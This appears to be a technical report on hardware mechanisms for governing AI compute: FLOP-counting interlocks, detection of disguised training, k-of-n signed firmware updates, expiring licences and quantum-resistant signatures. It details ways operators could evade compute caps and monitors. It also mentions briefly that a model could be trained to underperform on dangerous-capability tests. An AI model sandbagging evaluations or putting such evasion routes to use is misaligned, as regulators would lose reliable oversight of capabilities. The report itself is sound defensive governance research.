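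One running total per accelerator would be simpler than separate entries, but it would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. B's message carries a total of 3,000. A adds this to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. With separate entries, B's message lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A keeps its own 2,000, adds B's 1,000, and gets 3,000.

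The error would grow quickly in training, where accelerators exchange results constantly. Two accelerators that kept adding each other's totals would double them every time, so 77 exchanges could turn 1,000 FLOP into more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Keeping the higher count also makes late or repeated messages harmless, because an old count can't replace a newer one.

The method can overcount because it counts all computation that could have influenced a result. If 10,000 B200s run at 40% of their 8-bit rate and share data, the total on their combined list reaches the cap in about 64 days, even if they spent that time on many small jobs. To avoid this, the owner has to restart the chips between jobs.

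It can also undercount. Petrie and Aarne mention work on messages that are never sent, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning for training. If a thousand accelerators each attempt a problem and only the successful one passes on its answer, the other 999 never appear on the list. The policy could require every accelerator in a job to report its count, but would then need a reliable way to identify which accelerators belong to the job.

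A device meant only for verification would sign the sum instead of blocking work. Petrie and colleagues describe "receipts" that other devices can combine and simplify, so that the final statement might show only that a model took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Proving that no larger run took place is harder, because the developer has to produce receipts that together account for the data centre's full capacity, including idle time, with none above the cap.

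### Data still being sent and data from outside

An interlock writes its list before it has finished sending the data that follows. The accelerator could do more work in the meantime and use it to change the end of the message, so the list would undercount the work behind the message. Petrie and Aarne therefore add an allowance to the local count in advance. If the accelerator exceeds the allowance before the transfer ends, the interlock halts the transfer. It also holds back incoming data until the transfer is complete, so new input can't affect the outgoing message.

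The resulting error is small. Sending 1 gigabyte over a 100 GB/s link takes 10 milliseconds, during which a B200 can perform at most 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> 8-bit operations. For a million accelerators, allowances of that size total 4.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, less than a millionth of the cap. The error doesn't build up over repeated transfers, because the receiver keeps the highest count rather than adding successive counts.

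Data from outside, such as training text and users' requests, is a bigger problem because it comes from equipment that has no interlock. A developer could train a model to just below the cap, save its weights, and load them as "training data" into a restarted cluster whose lists are empty. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering".

They suggest that the interlock record the size and hash of all outside data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. An auditor could later confirm having inspected data with that hash, perhaps by checking samples to see that people wrote it. Or the policy could accept data without inspection if an auditor or a public blockchain shows that the same hash existed some months earlier. Small amounts of data could enter without either check, as long as the interlock keeps a running total.

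An honest developer doesn't need these routes to resume a run after a crash. The interlock can attach a signed copy of its list to the saved weights, so that loading the weights also restores the list. However, each restart creates new session identities, which add entries to the list. If all 466 interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 run had restarted all 16,000 GPUs, the list would have grown to about 7.5 million entries. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting some devices summarise the counts of whole groups, which would also shorten this list.

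The allowance for small amounts of unexplained data leaves another gap. Petrie and colleagues point out that a developer could train several networks separately, each below the cap, and combine them into a larger system that needs little communication between its parts. They expect smaller parts to limit the whole system's capability, so a regulator could compensate by lowering the cap. New architectures could prove that expectation wrong.

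### The list compared with a full log

Each entry takes 28 bytes, with 16 for the session identity and 12 for the count. A list of a million sources therefore takes 28 megabytes, which a 100 GB/s link can carry in about 0.3 milliseconds. Entries for outside data are larger because a hash takes 32 bytes. The list adds about 3% to a 1-gigabyte transfer but would double the size of a 28-megabyte one. Accelerators that exchange many small messages might therefore have to send only the entries that have changed.

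A log of every operation would support more policies than the list, but it is far larger. The list takes 2.8 megabytes for 100,000 accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about ten kernels (small programs) a second and that describing each takes about 1 kilobyte. At that rate, one accelerator's log reaches 78 gigabytes in 90 days, which fits easily on an ordinary drive. But if every device has to store the whole history of its data, that history grows by 1 gigabyte a second for 100,000 accelerators. For a million, it grows by 10 gigabytes a second, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write.

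A regulator can use the list to answer only one question, though. If the regulator later needs to know whether a run used reinforcement learning, the list's session identities and counts won't show that, but the kernel logs might. Each device could keep its own log, which auditors could read only after an incident, as investigators do with an aircraft's flight recorder, or after a fixed delay, when the developer's methods are less sensitive. A regulator could also run improved software over old logs, so a developer who cheated would have to worry about future checks as well as current ones.

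### How much a three-month delay slows a developer

Petrie and Aarne consider a rule that halts each workload at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and delays outside data by three months before it can enter. A developer who wanted to train a model with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have to save the weights, wait, and start again. They say this would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

Ten runs have nine three-month gaps between them, so the waiting takes 27 months. It takes 30 only if the final result must also wait before anyone can use it. Each run also takes about 6.4 days on 100,000 B200s at 40% of their 8-bit rate, so the whole process takes about 29 months. Without the cap it would take 64 days.

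The cluster can train other models during the gaps, which matters more than the arithmetic slip. About fifteen models could take turns on the same accelerators, so the rule would delay each one by more than two years without reducing the total amount of training. A government could therefore use the rule to gain time to prepare for more capable models, but not to reduce their number.

### Where the count comes from

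All of this assumes that the interlock can determine how many operations its accelerator has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the accelerator's performance counters, examining the kernels sent to it, or estimating the number from its power use. The first two methods rely on the accelerator to report accurately or to execute its instructions as given. Power is attractive because an outside meter can measure it without relying on the accelerator to do either.

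Power draw is a poor measure of how many operations a chip performs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work even a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, the supply voltage and where the data is stored, and the operator controls all of these. An operator can therefore run the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work.

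Using measurements from Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues put the upper limit on hidden work at 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. This limit assumes the worst case for every unknown at once, but one specific schedule hid work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity. Under the strictest conditions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the upper limit fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

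In 90 days, 10,000 B200s can perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> 8-bit operations. If the same fractions applied to them, the 0.41 schedule would hide 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than the entire cap. Even the strictest conditions would allow 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> hidden operations. A power meter could expose a badly falsified count, but the chip still needs a trustworthy counter.

That counter also affects how a regulator can define the cap. An A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second but only 312 trillion 16-bit floating-point ones. A rule that counted only floating-point operations would miss the integer operations, which is presumably why the US order covered both. A later regulator might want to count a 16-bit operation for more than an 8-bit one, but software can apply such weights only if the hardware records each format separately.

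### Recognising training with simpler sensors

Until someone builds a working interlock, a verifier would have to rely on simpler sensors, and would first have to determine whether a cluster is training a model. O'Gara and colleagues suggest checking the number of accelerators, whether they run steadily near peak speed, and the pattern of communication between chips. Four studies from 2026 tested other signals.

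| Study | Sensor | Test | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings built into the GPU, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on the power cable, 10 million samples a second | 1,610 five-second recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy without disguise | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
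| Kimpson | Current probe on the power cable, 200,000 samples a second | 23.4 hours on one H200 | At least 99.9% of prohibited training samples flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power meter for a whole facility, at least twice a second | Simulation | At least 96% detected | As little as 27% of five-minute samples, but at least 87% of day-long runs |

Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to detect training from readings such as power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to catch them. In the most successful disguise, an attacker who knew how the classifier worked mixed small model updates into ordinary inference, the running of a finished model. Disguised training was much easier to catch when it ran across several GPUs, and the classifier detected at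 least 99.6% of it. A training run near 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs thousands of GPUs.

False alarms would still be a burden. The classifier labelled about 3% of non-training work as training, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs doing no training could produce about 3,000 false labels at any moment.

The readings also pass through software controlled by the operator, who could replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their result depends on a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed messages to the verifier, and secure boot for the monitoring software. A fixed core could provide much of this, and the classifier could then be delivered as an ordinary update.

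In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured a GPU's power use without relying on the operator's software, by clamping their own probe around the power cable. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, then added 680 recordings of disguised training. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimiser update, when the weights change. An extra rule that checked for this dip caught nearly all the cases the classifier had missed.

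A permanent sensor might not need to be especially fast. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and the classifier did almost as well when they kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 a second. Future disguises could make the discarded detail useful, though.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead has the operator declare all permitted work. The monitor learns what that work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of disguised training. In tests it caught every hidden episode, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

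The weak point is the verifier's recording of permitted work, because the operator controls the GPU at the time. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one hidden run completely, and no alarm revealed the problem. Kimpson also tested only one small model, with 168 million parameters, and a short list of permitted work. A commercial data centre would have to declare far more kinds of work, and it is unclear whether hidden training would still stand out.

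*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used a simulation to look for the roughly once-a-second rhythm in which accelerators compute and then exchange results. An operator could blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle, but then needed 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well. Other repetitive work can also set off the meter, because it detects the rhythm rather than training itself.

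A verifier might learn something about how a GPU is used even without trusted readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) found that delays in computation and memory access reveal patterns of use when neither the GPU nor its host computer is trustworthy.

These methods could show that a cluster declared for inference is training a model. A verifier could then use the number of chips and the time they ran to calculate the most operations the cluster could have performed. The methods could not enforce the cap alone, because none of them measures how many operations went into a model. Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their methods converge, which is a good reason to keep the classifier in updatable software and make only the sensors permanent.

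### Changing the policy three times

Suppose the chips are in use and the regulator wants to lower the cap to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The counting method stays the same and only one number changes.

Even so, the hardware limits how low the cap can be set. An interlock built from a network card would miss runs that fit inside one NVL72 rack, so it couldn't enforce a cap near 10<sup>24</sup>.

Next, the regulator decides that a large model must pass an evaluation before its developer can export it from the cluster. This needs new code, which might work as follows:

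1. The interlock holds back any large transfer to outside equipment if the list behind it exceeds a set amount of compute.
2. The accelerator runs the evaluation on the model, and the guarantee processor rechecks a sample of the calculations.
3. The guarantee processor signs a certificate that links the result to a hash of the weights.
4. If the model has passed, the interlock releases the weights that match the hash.

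Petrie and colleagues add that the device could hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer, and that others have built a prototype of such an evaluation with existing confidential computing. The new code would also have to stop slow leaks. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, or 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the policy let 1 megabyte a second leave unchecked, an owner could export the whole model in just over nine days, so the interlock must also limit the total data that leaves.

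The certificate would show that the approved test ran on the right model, but not that the test measured the model's real abilities. A developer could train the model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. Petrie and colleagues regard this as a very difficult open problem, and better access to the chip would only partly solve it.

Finally, the regulator asks for a ban on malicious use. No update can enforce this, because a chip can't detect intent. An extra sensor wouldn't help either, since whether a use is malicious often depends on what someone does with the output after it leaves the device.

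The regulator could replace the ban with requirements that software can check. The policy might let a powerful model run only alongside an approved filter, or only on chips whose owners have passed an audit and hold a licence. The filter could misclassify the text of a request and the auditor could misjudge an applicant, but software could at least check that the filter was running and that the licence was valid.

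The first two changes work only because the hardware already has the necessary connections. A chip whose only sensor is a clock-cycle meter could enforce a time limit but could never trace the computation behind a model, whatever software it later received. A device that can't read the accelerator's memory couldn't confirm which model had taken the evaluation. Designers have a reason to include more sensors and data paths than the first policy needs, since nobody can add them to a finished chip. But future policies could also use each one to monitor or restrict the chip's owner, so designers have to set limits on those policies when they choose the sensors and data paths.

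## Authorising policy updates and making sure they are installed

Each of those policy changes would reach the chip as a file from outside, so the chip needs a rule for accepting or rejecting it. A phone usually accepts an update signed by its manufacturer. For a flexHEG device, Petrie and Aarne propose k-of-n signing, in which an update is valid once at least k of n named approvers have signed it. An owner who dislikes the new rule can still leave a valid update uninstalled.

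### Counting the signatures

Petrie and Aarne give the check as a short piece of pseudocode. It takes four inputs: the firmware file, the signatures that came with it (each labelled with a signer's name), the list of approvers with their public keys, and the number k. With five approvers and a k of three, it works like this:

1. The chip calculates the SHA-256 hash of the firmware file, a 32-byte fingerprint. This hash is what the approvers sign.
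2. It starts an empty set of valid signers.
3. It takes the next signature and looks up the signer's name. If the name isn't on the list of approvers, it skips the signature.
4. If the name is already in the set, it skips the signature. Otherwise one approver could submit the same signature three times.
5. It fetches that approver's public key and tests the signature against the hash. If the signature is valid, the name goes into the set.
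6. As soon as the set contains three names, the chip accepts the update.
7. If the signatures run out first, the chip rejects the update.

A real design needs a few more checks. The pseudocode recognises duplicates by name, so if the same public key appeared under two names, its holder would count twice. It also doesn't check k. With k set to six, no update could pass, and with k set to zero, a single signature would be enough. The chip should refuse any list that repeats a key or sets k below one or above the number of keys. It also has to run the same copy of the file that it hashed, or an owner could swap the file after the check.

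### What the signatures have to cover

The signatures protect only what is inside the hashed file. If the version number were on a separate label, an owner could write a higher number on an old release and present it as new. Aarne and Petrie put each update's lifetime in the update itself, but the pseudocode doesn't show this field or any other. A complete file would probably need at least these:

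| Field | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Version number | An owner passes off an old release as a new one |
| Expiry date | An owner runs an old policy forever |
| Last date for installation | Someone completes an abandoned proposal years later |
| Type of message | Someone presents a signature on an extension as approval of new code |
| Device model | A chip installs firmware meant for different hardware |
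| Serial number of the approver list | A signature from before a change of approvers counts afterwards |

The last date for installation matters because approvers can't take back a signature. Suppose two of five approvers sign a proposed version 12 and the other three refuse. The two signatures remain valid, so a thief who later stole a third approver's key could add the last signature needed. Chips already running version 13 would reject the file, but a chip still running version 11 would accept it unless that last date had passed.

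### Different thresholds for numbers and code

Lowering the compute cap changes one number, while requiring an evaluation before export needs new code. Petrie and Aarne suggest that updates that add new code should need more signatures. A whole-system update might need a supermajority, while a change to a parameter file might need a smaller majority, provided the new value stays within a set range.

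With five approvers, for example, three could move the cap anywhere between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, while new code would need four. The range is essential because changing a number can have as much effect as changing code. A cap of zero, for instance, would switch off every chip. Changing the range must therefore also require four signatures. Otherwise, three approvers could widen it and then choose any value.

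The chip also has to determine the type of update from the file's contents, because if it trusted a label, three approvers could mark new code as a parameter change. A parameter file should contain only a few fixed-length numbers, because malformed data in a more complicated format could exploit a firmware bug and run as code.

An update can also change the approvers, how many votes each one has, or the thresholds. Chips in storage complicate this, even when the rule for replacing the list of approvers is part of the fixed core. A chip that has spent three years in a warehouse still has an old list. It needs every later list in order, because the approvers on each list sign the next one, so someone has to keep all the lists available. The chip would also accept a false list from anyone who had stolen enough of the retired keys, so approvers should destroy their old keys once they no longer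 need them.

### Stolen keys and missing keys

If any three of five keys can approve an update, a thief with three keys can forge one. If three approvers lose their keys or refuse to sign, the remaining two cannot approve any update. In general, when an update needs k of n keys, forging one takes k keys and blocking one takes n − k + 1.

Aarne and Petrie write that if new rules need k of n votes to pass, a state needs n − k votes to block them by itself. The correct number is n − k + 1. If three of five votes are required, a state with two votes cannot block an update, because the other three are enough to pass it. If approval must be unanimous, their formula gives zero, but blocking an update takes one vote.

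The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so making forgery harder makes blocking easier. To see how much this matters, suppose that over the life of a chip each key has a 5% chance of theft and, separately, a 5% chance of loss:

| Signatures needed, out of five | Keys needed to forge | Chance of forgery | Keys needed to block | Chance that losses block updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 5 | 0.00003% |
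| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 23% |

These percentages assume that the thefts and losses are independent. They would be much too low if all five approvers kept their keys in the same model of security device and that device had a flaw. They also leave out deliberate refusal, which is the more likely way for states to block an update.

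### Unanimous approval by a few major states

Aarne and Petrie's basic design, at the bottom of that table, requires every approver to sign. They envisage the approvers as a small group of major states or blocs. Smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a reason to join.

They prefer unanimity because a majority could use the rules against a minority. For instance, it could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. Each major state would probably insist on enough votes to veto such rules, which would bring the system close to unanimity. But some states might want a majority to have this power, since it could stop one country from gaining too much control over AI. A state might agree to that if it didn't know whether it would be in the minority.

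Requiring unanimity makes it harder to add restrictions needed for safety. Even the approver least worried about the risk must agree, and each additional approver makes an objection more likely. Negotiations also take longer, which could be a serious problem if AI develops quickly.

The risk of lost keys is easier to reduce. Each approver could divide its signing power among five offices, so that any three of them together could sign. Under the same 5% assumption, the chance that lost keys would leave at least one of the five approvers unable to sign would fall from 23% to about 0.6%. This would not help if an approver refused to sign.

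### Why the permission to run has to expire

Owners can be left to install updates on a device used only for verification, but not on one that enforces rules. Sending a shutdown command to chips that miss an update wouldn't help because, as Petrie points out, an owner can block the command by shielding the chip and disconnecting it from the internet.

The permission to run therefore has to expire, so that the owner must deliver a new one to keep the chip working. The flexHEG papers describe two ways to do this.

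Petrie and Aarne use an operating licence that also states the lowest firmware version the chip may run. If approvers release version 8 and every new licence requires it, a chip on version 7 stops when its current licence ends.

Aarne and Petrie instead give each firmware update a lifetime, for example three months. When the lifetime ends, the device locks down or falls back to a baseline ruleset. The first versions might last only one month so that approvers could fix bugs quickly, and later versions could last longer once the firmware had proved stable.

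The main difference is that a licence can apply to a single chip, while an update lifetime applies to every chip alike. A government could therefore refuse licences for chips that had gone missing, which would help reassure other states that nobody was using them in a secret data centre. But it could just as easily refuse a licence to a political opponent. To limit this abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence could need a signature from only one of several major states, so that anyone's chips would shut down only if all of those states refused to sign.

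That safeguard conflicts with the minimum version number. If any state can issue a licence alone, it can issue one that still accepts version 7, and its own chips never have to update. One solution would be to let a single state sign the time allowance but require the full group of approvers to sign a separate statement setting the minimum version. That statement would need its own expiry date, or the owner could keep using an old one.

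### Keeping track of used licences

The chip also has to remember which licences it has used. If it stores the record in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory, use the licence, and then restore the old copy to use the licence again. Fuses prevent this, but Petrie guessed in 2024 that an existing chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. At one bit per licence, 100 bits would last about 25 years with 90-day licences but less than two years with weekly ones.

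A chip without enough fuses can put a fresh random number in each request instead, as Petrie's off-switch does. This also prevents owners from stockpiling licences, provided the chip accepts an answer only to its most recent request. If owners can stockpile licences, a regulator could ask, before issuing more, for an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

### Clocks and isolated sites

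*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that licences can be delivered by hand to an isolated site. *Resourced Authority* separates a slow online process that decides whether to issue licences from a fast offline process that meters the chip's use.

Some sites also need to be certain that no data can leave. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, the one-way link that Dalrymple proposed for location checks. A chip behind a data diode can't send out a request containing a random number, so it needs a secure clock. Every chip could then receive the same short licence, such as "version 8 or later may run until noon on Friday". Dalrymple imagines broadcasting rules in this form.

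A site could instead let a person carry the requests off site. A 128-bit random number takes only 32 characters to write down, so a guard could check the length of every message. But the guard couldn't tell a random number from a stolen encryption key, so the clock is better for the most sensitive work.

If a chip counts working cycles instead, an owner who uses it half the time can make an allowance of 90 days of use last 180 calendar days, and keep the old policy for that long.

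### How long an old policy can survive

The following timeline shows what happens with 90-day licences if one owner wants to avoid a new rule:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The owner installs a 90-day licence that accepts version 7 or later |
| 1 | Approvers release version 8 with a stricter rule, and all new licences require it |
| 1 to 90 | Other owners install version 8, while this one keeps running version 7 |
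| 90 | The licence expires and the accelerator stops |
| After 90 | The owner has to install version 8 to use the chip again |

The old policy stays in force for 89 days here, or for the full 90 if the new version appears just after the owner installs the licence. If the owner already has the next licence too, the old policy can stay in force for 180 days. Petrie's 2024 scheme would ideally let chips store several licences to avoid interruptions, so a regulator would have to limit how many it issued in advance.

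Shorter licences close this gap but must be renewed more often. The last column of the next table is based on 100,000 chips, each with a separate licence.

| Licence length | Renewals a year | Licences for 100,000 chips in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | About 4 | 4.1 million |
| 7 days | 52 | 52 million |
| 1 day | 365 | 365 million |
| 10 minutes | 52,560 | 53 billion |

At Dalrymple's interval of ten minutes, there would be 52,560 policy updates a year, too many for approvers to study. Software would have to sign most of them, using keys on connected computers that are easier to attack than offline keys in a vault. The connected keys should therefore authorise only very limited changes, such as lowering a cap within its permitted range. New code should still need signatures from offline keys.

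Very short licences also make the chips easy to disrupt. With a ten-minute licence, anyone who jammed the broadcast for 15 minutes could shut down a data centre. Petrie recommends that licences last long enough, perhaps several days, for operators to restore communication by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier. If chips also had to restart for each ten-minute licence, large training runs would be impractical.

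The interval between policy updates doesn't have to match the length of a licence. Approvers could offer a new policy every ten minutes and issue licences that last a week. Cooperative owners would then have an emergency rule almost immediately, and the others would have it within seven days. If a week would be too long in an emergency, licences would have to be shorter.

### When approvers can't agree

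If approvers can't agree on the next update before the current policy expires, every device locks down. One approver could exploit this by refusing to sign until the others give in to unrelated demands.

With the extensions that Aarne and Petrie propose, every approver would still have to approve new rules, but a majority, or even one, could keep the old rules in force. If two of three approvers must sign an extension, any two can threaten to shut down all the chips and make demands of the third. If one signature is enough, nobody can cause a shutdown alone, but any approver can keep the old rules in force indefinitely.

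Aarne and Petrie also consider treating the veto as desirable. AI development could then continue only with the consent of every major state, which some people may think appropriate for a technology that could endanger everyone. The veto would be easier to accept if it applied only to chips used for research. Hospitals and power companies shouldn't lose their AI systems because a negotiation has failed, so chips that run finished models could be permanently authorised for that use.

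### Secret extensions

An extension that only a few approvers need to sign allows a new kind of cheating. Suppose five states discover a serious risk and all sign a stricter version 8. One of them then secretly signs an extension of version 7 for its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that version 8 exists, so they continue to enforce version 7.

Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies:

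- Require more signatures for an extension. This makes secrecy harder, since more states have to take part, but it also makes it easier for a small group to force a shutdown.
- Have chips attest to their firmware version. Rollback protection would stop them from returning to version 7 after the check. But a state could claim that some chips had disappeared in transit when it had really moved them to a secret site.
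- Keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor. This device would number or date everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting messages.

The last idea would deal with the cause of the problem, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Backup copies are one difficulty. Petrie recommends keeping several in different places, but two devices with the same key could each sign a different message, and neither would have a record of the conflict.

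It is also much easier to prove that someone has signed an update, since the signature is the evidence, than to prove that they haven't. Petrie and Aarne note that proving a signature's absence would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. Dalrymple's requirement that policies be public suggests another approach, in which chips could accept an extension only with a signed receipt from a public log. A state that wanted to keep an extension secret would then also need help from whoever ran the log.

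### Late installation

A state can gain an advantage by installing an update last, even without a secret signature. If its rivals adopt a stricter rule on day 1 and it waits until day 90, only it is free to break the rule in between. That is long enough for 10,000 B200s to complete a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

States could respond by demanding attestations and threatening to retaliate against anyone who was late. Giving the update a starting date as well as an expiry date could also help. Every owner would install version 8 in advance, but its new rule would take effect only on the day version 7 expired. Nobody would gain from waiting, because all chips would change together.

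A common starting date for a new rule requires synchronised clocks and a shared expiry date, so it wouldn't work with licences that run for 90 days from whenever an owner installs them. It also delays the rule for cooperative owners, who would otherwise adopt it at once. Approvers might therefore use a common starting date for ordinary changes and immediate installation for emergencies, accepting that some owners will be late.

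### Choosing signatures that will last for ten years

All these rules depend on nobody being able to forge a signature. Requiring several approvers protects against the theft of individual keys, but not against a flaw in the mathematics that all the keys share. If someone could calculate private keys from public ones, they could forge all five approvers' signatures.

A large quantum computer could break common signature schemes such as RSA and ECDSA. Petrie's main off-switch design uses ECDSA because a compact circuit for it needs only about 9,000 logic gates. But a chip sold in 2028 might still be running in 2038, and Regenscheid (2026) lists a proposal by NIST, the US standards agency, to discourage such schemes after 2030 and ban them after 2035. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order has since moved the federal deadline for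 completing the switch to quantum-resistant methods from 2035 to 2030, and that new purchases for national security systems must use them from 1 January 2027.

NIST's main replacement for existing signature schemes is ML-DSA. It relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To save space and time, it uses lattices with extra algebraic structure. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

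The algorithm doesn't break ML-DSA. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to attack its smallest version. If the lattice has a fixed number of structured parts and the size *n* of each part grows, the attack takes about *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup> steps, a number that rises much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and becomes more secure by adding parts instead. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack gains its advantage only at sizes far beyond those in the standards.

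On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster. Otto reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon. It recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly.

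A fixed core can follow the first two recommendations but not the third. Ryan advises current users of ML-DSA to do nothing for now and prepare to switch if the standards change, which is sensible for a web server. A chip can't switch if its signature check is in permanent circuits. NIST (2025) uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to replace algorithms without interrupting a system, and a permanent signature check lacks this ability by design. The signature scheme in the core therefore needs a wider safety margin than one in software.

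*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies have also told the US government about discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. Officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but a designer choosing a scheme that will be used for ten years has to allow for more such discoveries in that time.

### Hash-based signatures

A signature scheme built only from a hash function is probably the most cautious choice for the core. The k-of-n check already relies on SHA-256, because anyone who could make a harmful file with the same hash as an approved one could reuse its signatures. A hash-based scheme therefore adds little to what the designer has to trust, and the lattice results don't affect it.

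NIST has already standardised one such scheme, SLH-DSA, but its signatures are large. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposes versions with smaller signatures for uses such as signing firmware, with a limit of 2<sup>24</sup> (about 16.8 million) signatures per key. The table compares the schemes at their highest security level, using sizes from Regenscheid and from *Smaller SLH-DSA* (Dang, 2025).

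| Scheme | Mathematical basis | Public key | Signature | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA | Structured lattices | 2,592 bytes | About 4,600 bytes | No practical limit |
| SLH-DSA, standard | Hash function | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes | 2<sup>64</sup> |
| SLH-DSA, limited (draft) | Hash function | 64 bytes | 14,944 bytes | 2<sup>24</sup> |

Three limited signatures take about 45 kilobytes, compared with 14 for three ML-DSA signatures. The extra size hardly matters for an update that arrives every few months. The small public keys are a benefit, because five take 320 bytes and would fit in the 2 KiB of one-time-programmable memory on OpenTitan's first chip. Five ML-DSA keys take about 13,000 bytes, so that chip could permanently store only their fingerprints.

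Checking a limited signature is also fast, taking about 600 hash calculations compared with 4,700 for the standard version. Even if each calculation took 10,000 cycles on a 100-megahertz processor, checking three signatures would take less than a fifth of a second. Signing is much slower than with the standard version. In Dang's example for the lowest security level, a computer that makes a standard signature in 0.1 seconds needs 13.8 seconds for a limited one, even with part of the work done in advance and stored. At that speed, reaching the signature limit would take more than seven years of continuous signing.

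If each chip needed its own signature, weekly licences for 100,000 chips would reach the key's signature limit in a little over three years. The regulator can avoid this by arranging each week's licences in a tree of hashes and signing only the top. Each chip then receives that signature and the 17 hashes that connect its licence to the top. At 32 bytes each, the hashes add 544 bytes. Ten years of weekly licences would need only about 520 signatures, and even a new batch every ten minutes would need about 526,000 over the same period.

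Going slightly over the limit isn't a disaster either. Dang calculates that a key at the lowest level, intended for 128-bit security, still provides 112 bits after about 160 million signatures. Mistakes are more dangerous with older hash-based schemes. The IETF, which sets internet standards, describes one of these, LMS, as "stateful", meaning the signer has to record which parts of the key it has used. If someone restores an old backup and uses the same part to sign two messages, an attacker may be able to forge a signature on a third. Approvers who follow Petrie's advice to keep several backups would be safer with SLH-DSA.

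A designer could also require two signatures from each approver, one based on hashes and one on lattices, so that an attacker would have to break both schemes. Giving different schemes to different approvers is weaker. If two of five approvers used lattices, an attacker who broke that scheme would need only one more key to approve an update.

Petrie proposes even more variety among the thousands of circuits in his off-switch. Some could use secret keys shared with the regulator, and others could avoid cryptography altogether. For those without cryptography, the factory would store 10,000 secret bits in each circuit and give the regulator a copy. Each licence would have to reveal 50 of these bits, chosen at random by the chip. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know up to half the bits and would have to guess around 25 for the next licence. At one guess a second, trying every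 combination would take about a year. However, the regulator's copy would be an attractive target for thieves, which isn't a problem when the chip stores only public keys.

Hash-based signatures are less suitable for the chip's own attestations, because the chip has to make those signatures itself. Signing with the fastest standard version in Dang's figures takes about 645 million cycles on a server processor, which would take more than six seconds at 100 megahertz. ML-DSA in updatable firmware is more practical for everyday attestations. The factory could also give each chip a hash-based key, used only to certify a new attestation key if ML-DSA ever fails.

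## Limiting what future policies may require

Signature rules determine who can approve an update, but they don't limit its content. Suppose the approvers sign an update that lets an accelerator run only if it sends its logs to a ministry every night, or that sets the compute cap low enough to stop lawful research. The signatures are valid, so once the old version expires, the owner has to install the update or lose the use of the chip. An owner might refuse to buy such a chip unless its core permanently blocked some updates, whoever signed them.

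Dalrymple wanted flexHEG devices to offer this. In his February 2025 talk, updates could "irreversibly restrict" later policies, so that approvers could credibly promise never to use the chips against certain kinds of work. It might work like this:

1. The approvers sign a restriction, such as a ban on any rule that makes a chip report to an authority.
2. The core stores the restriction as one-way state, so later updates can add restrictions but never remove them.
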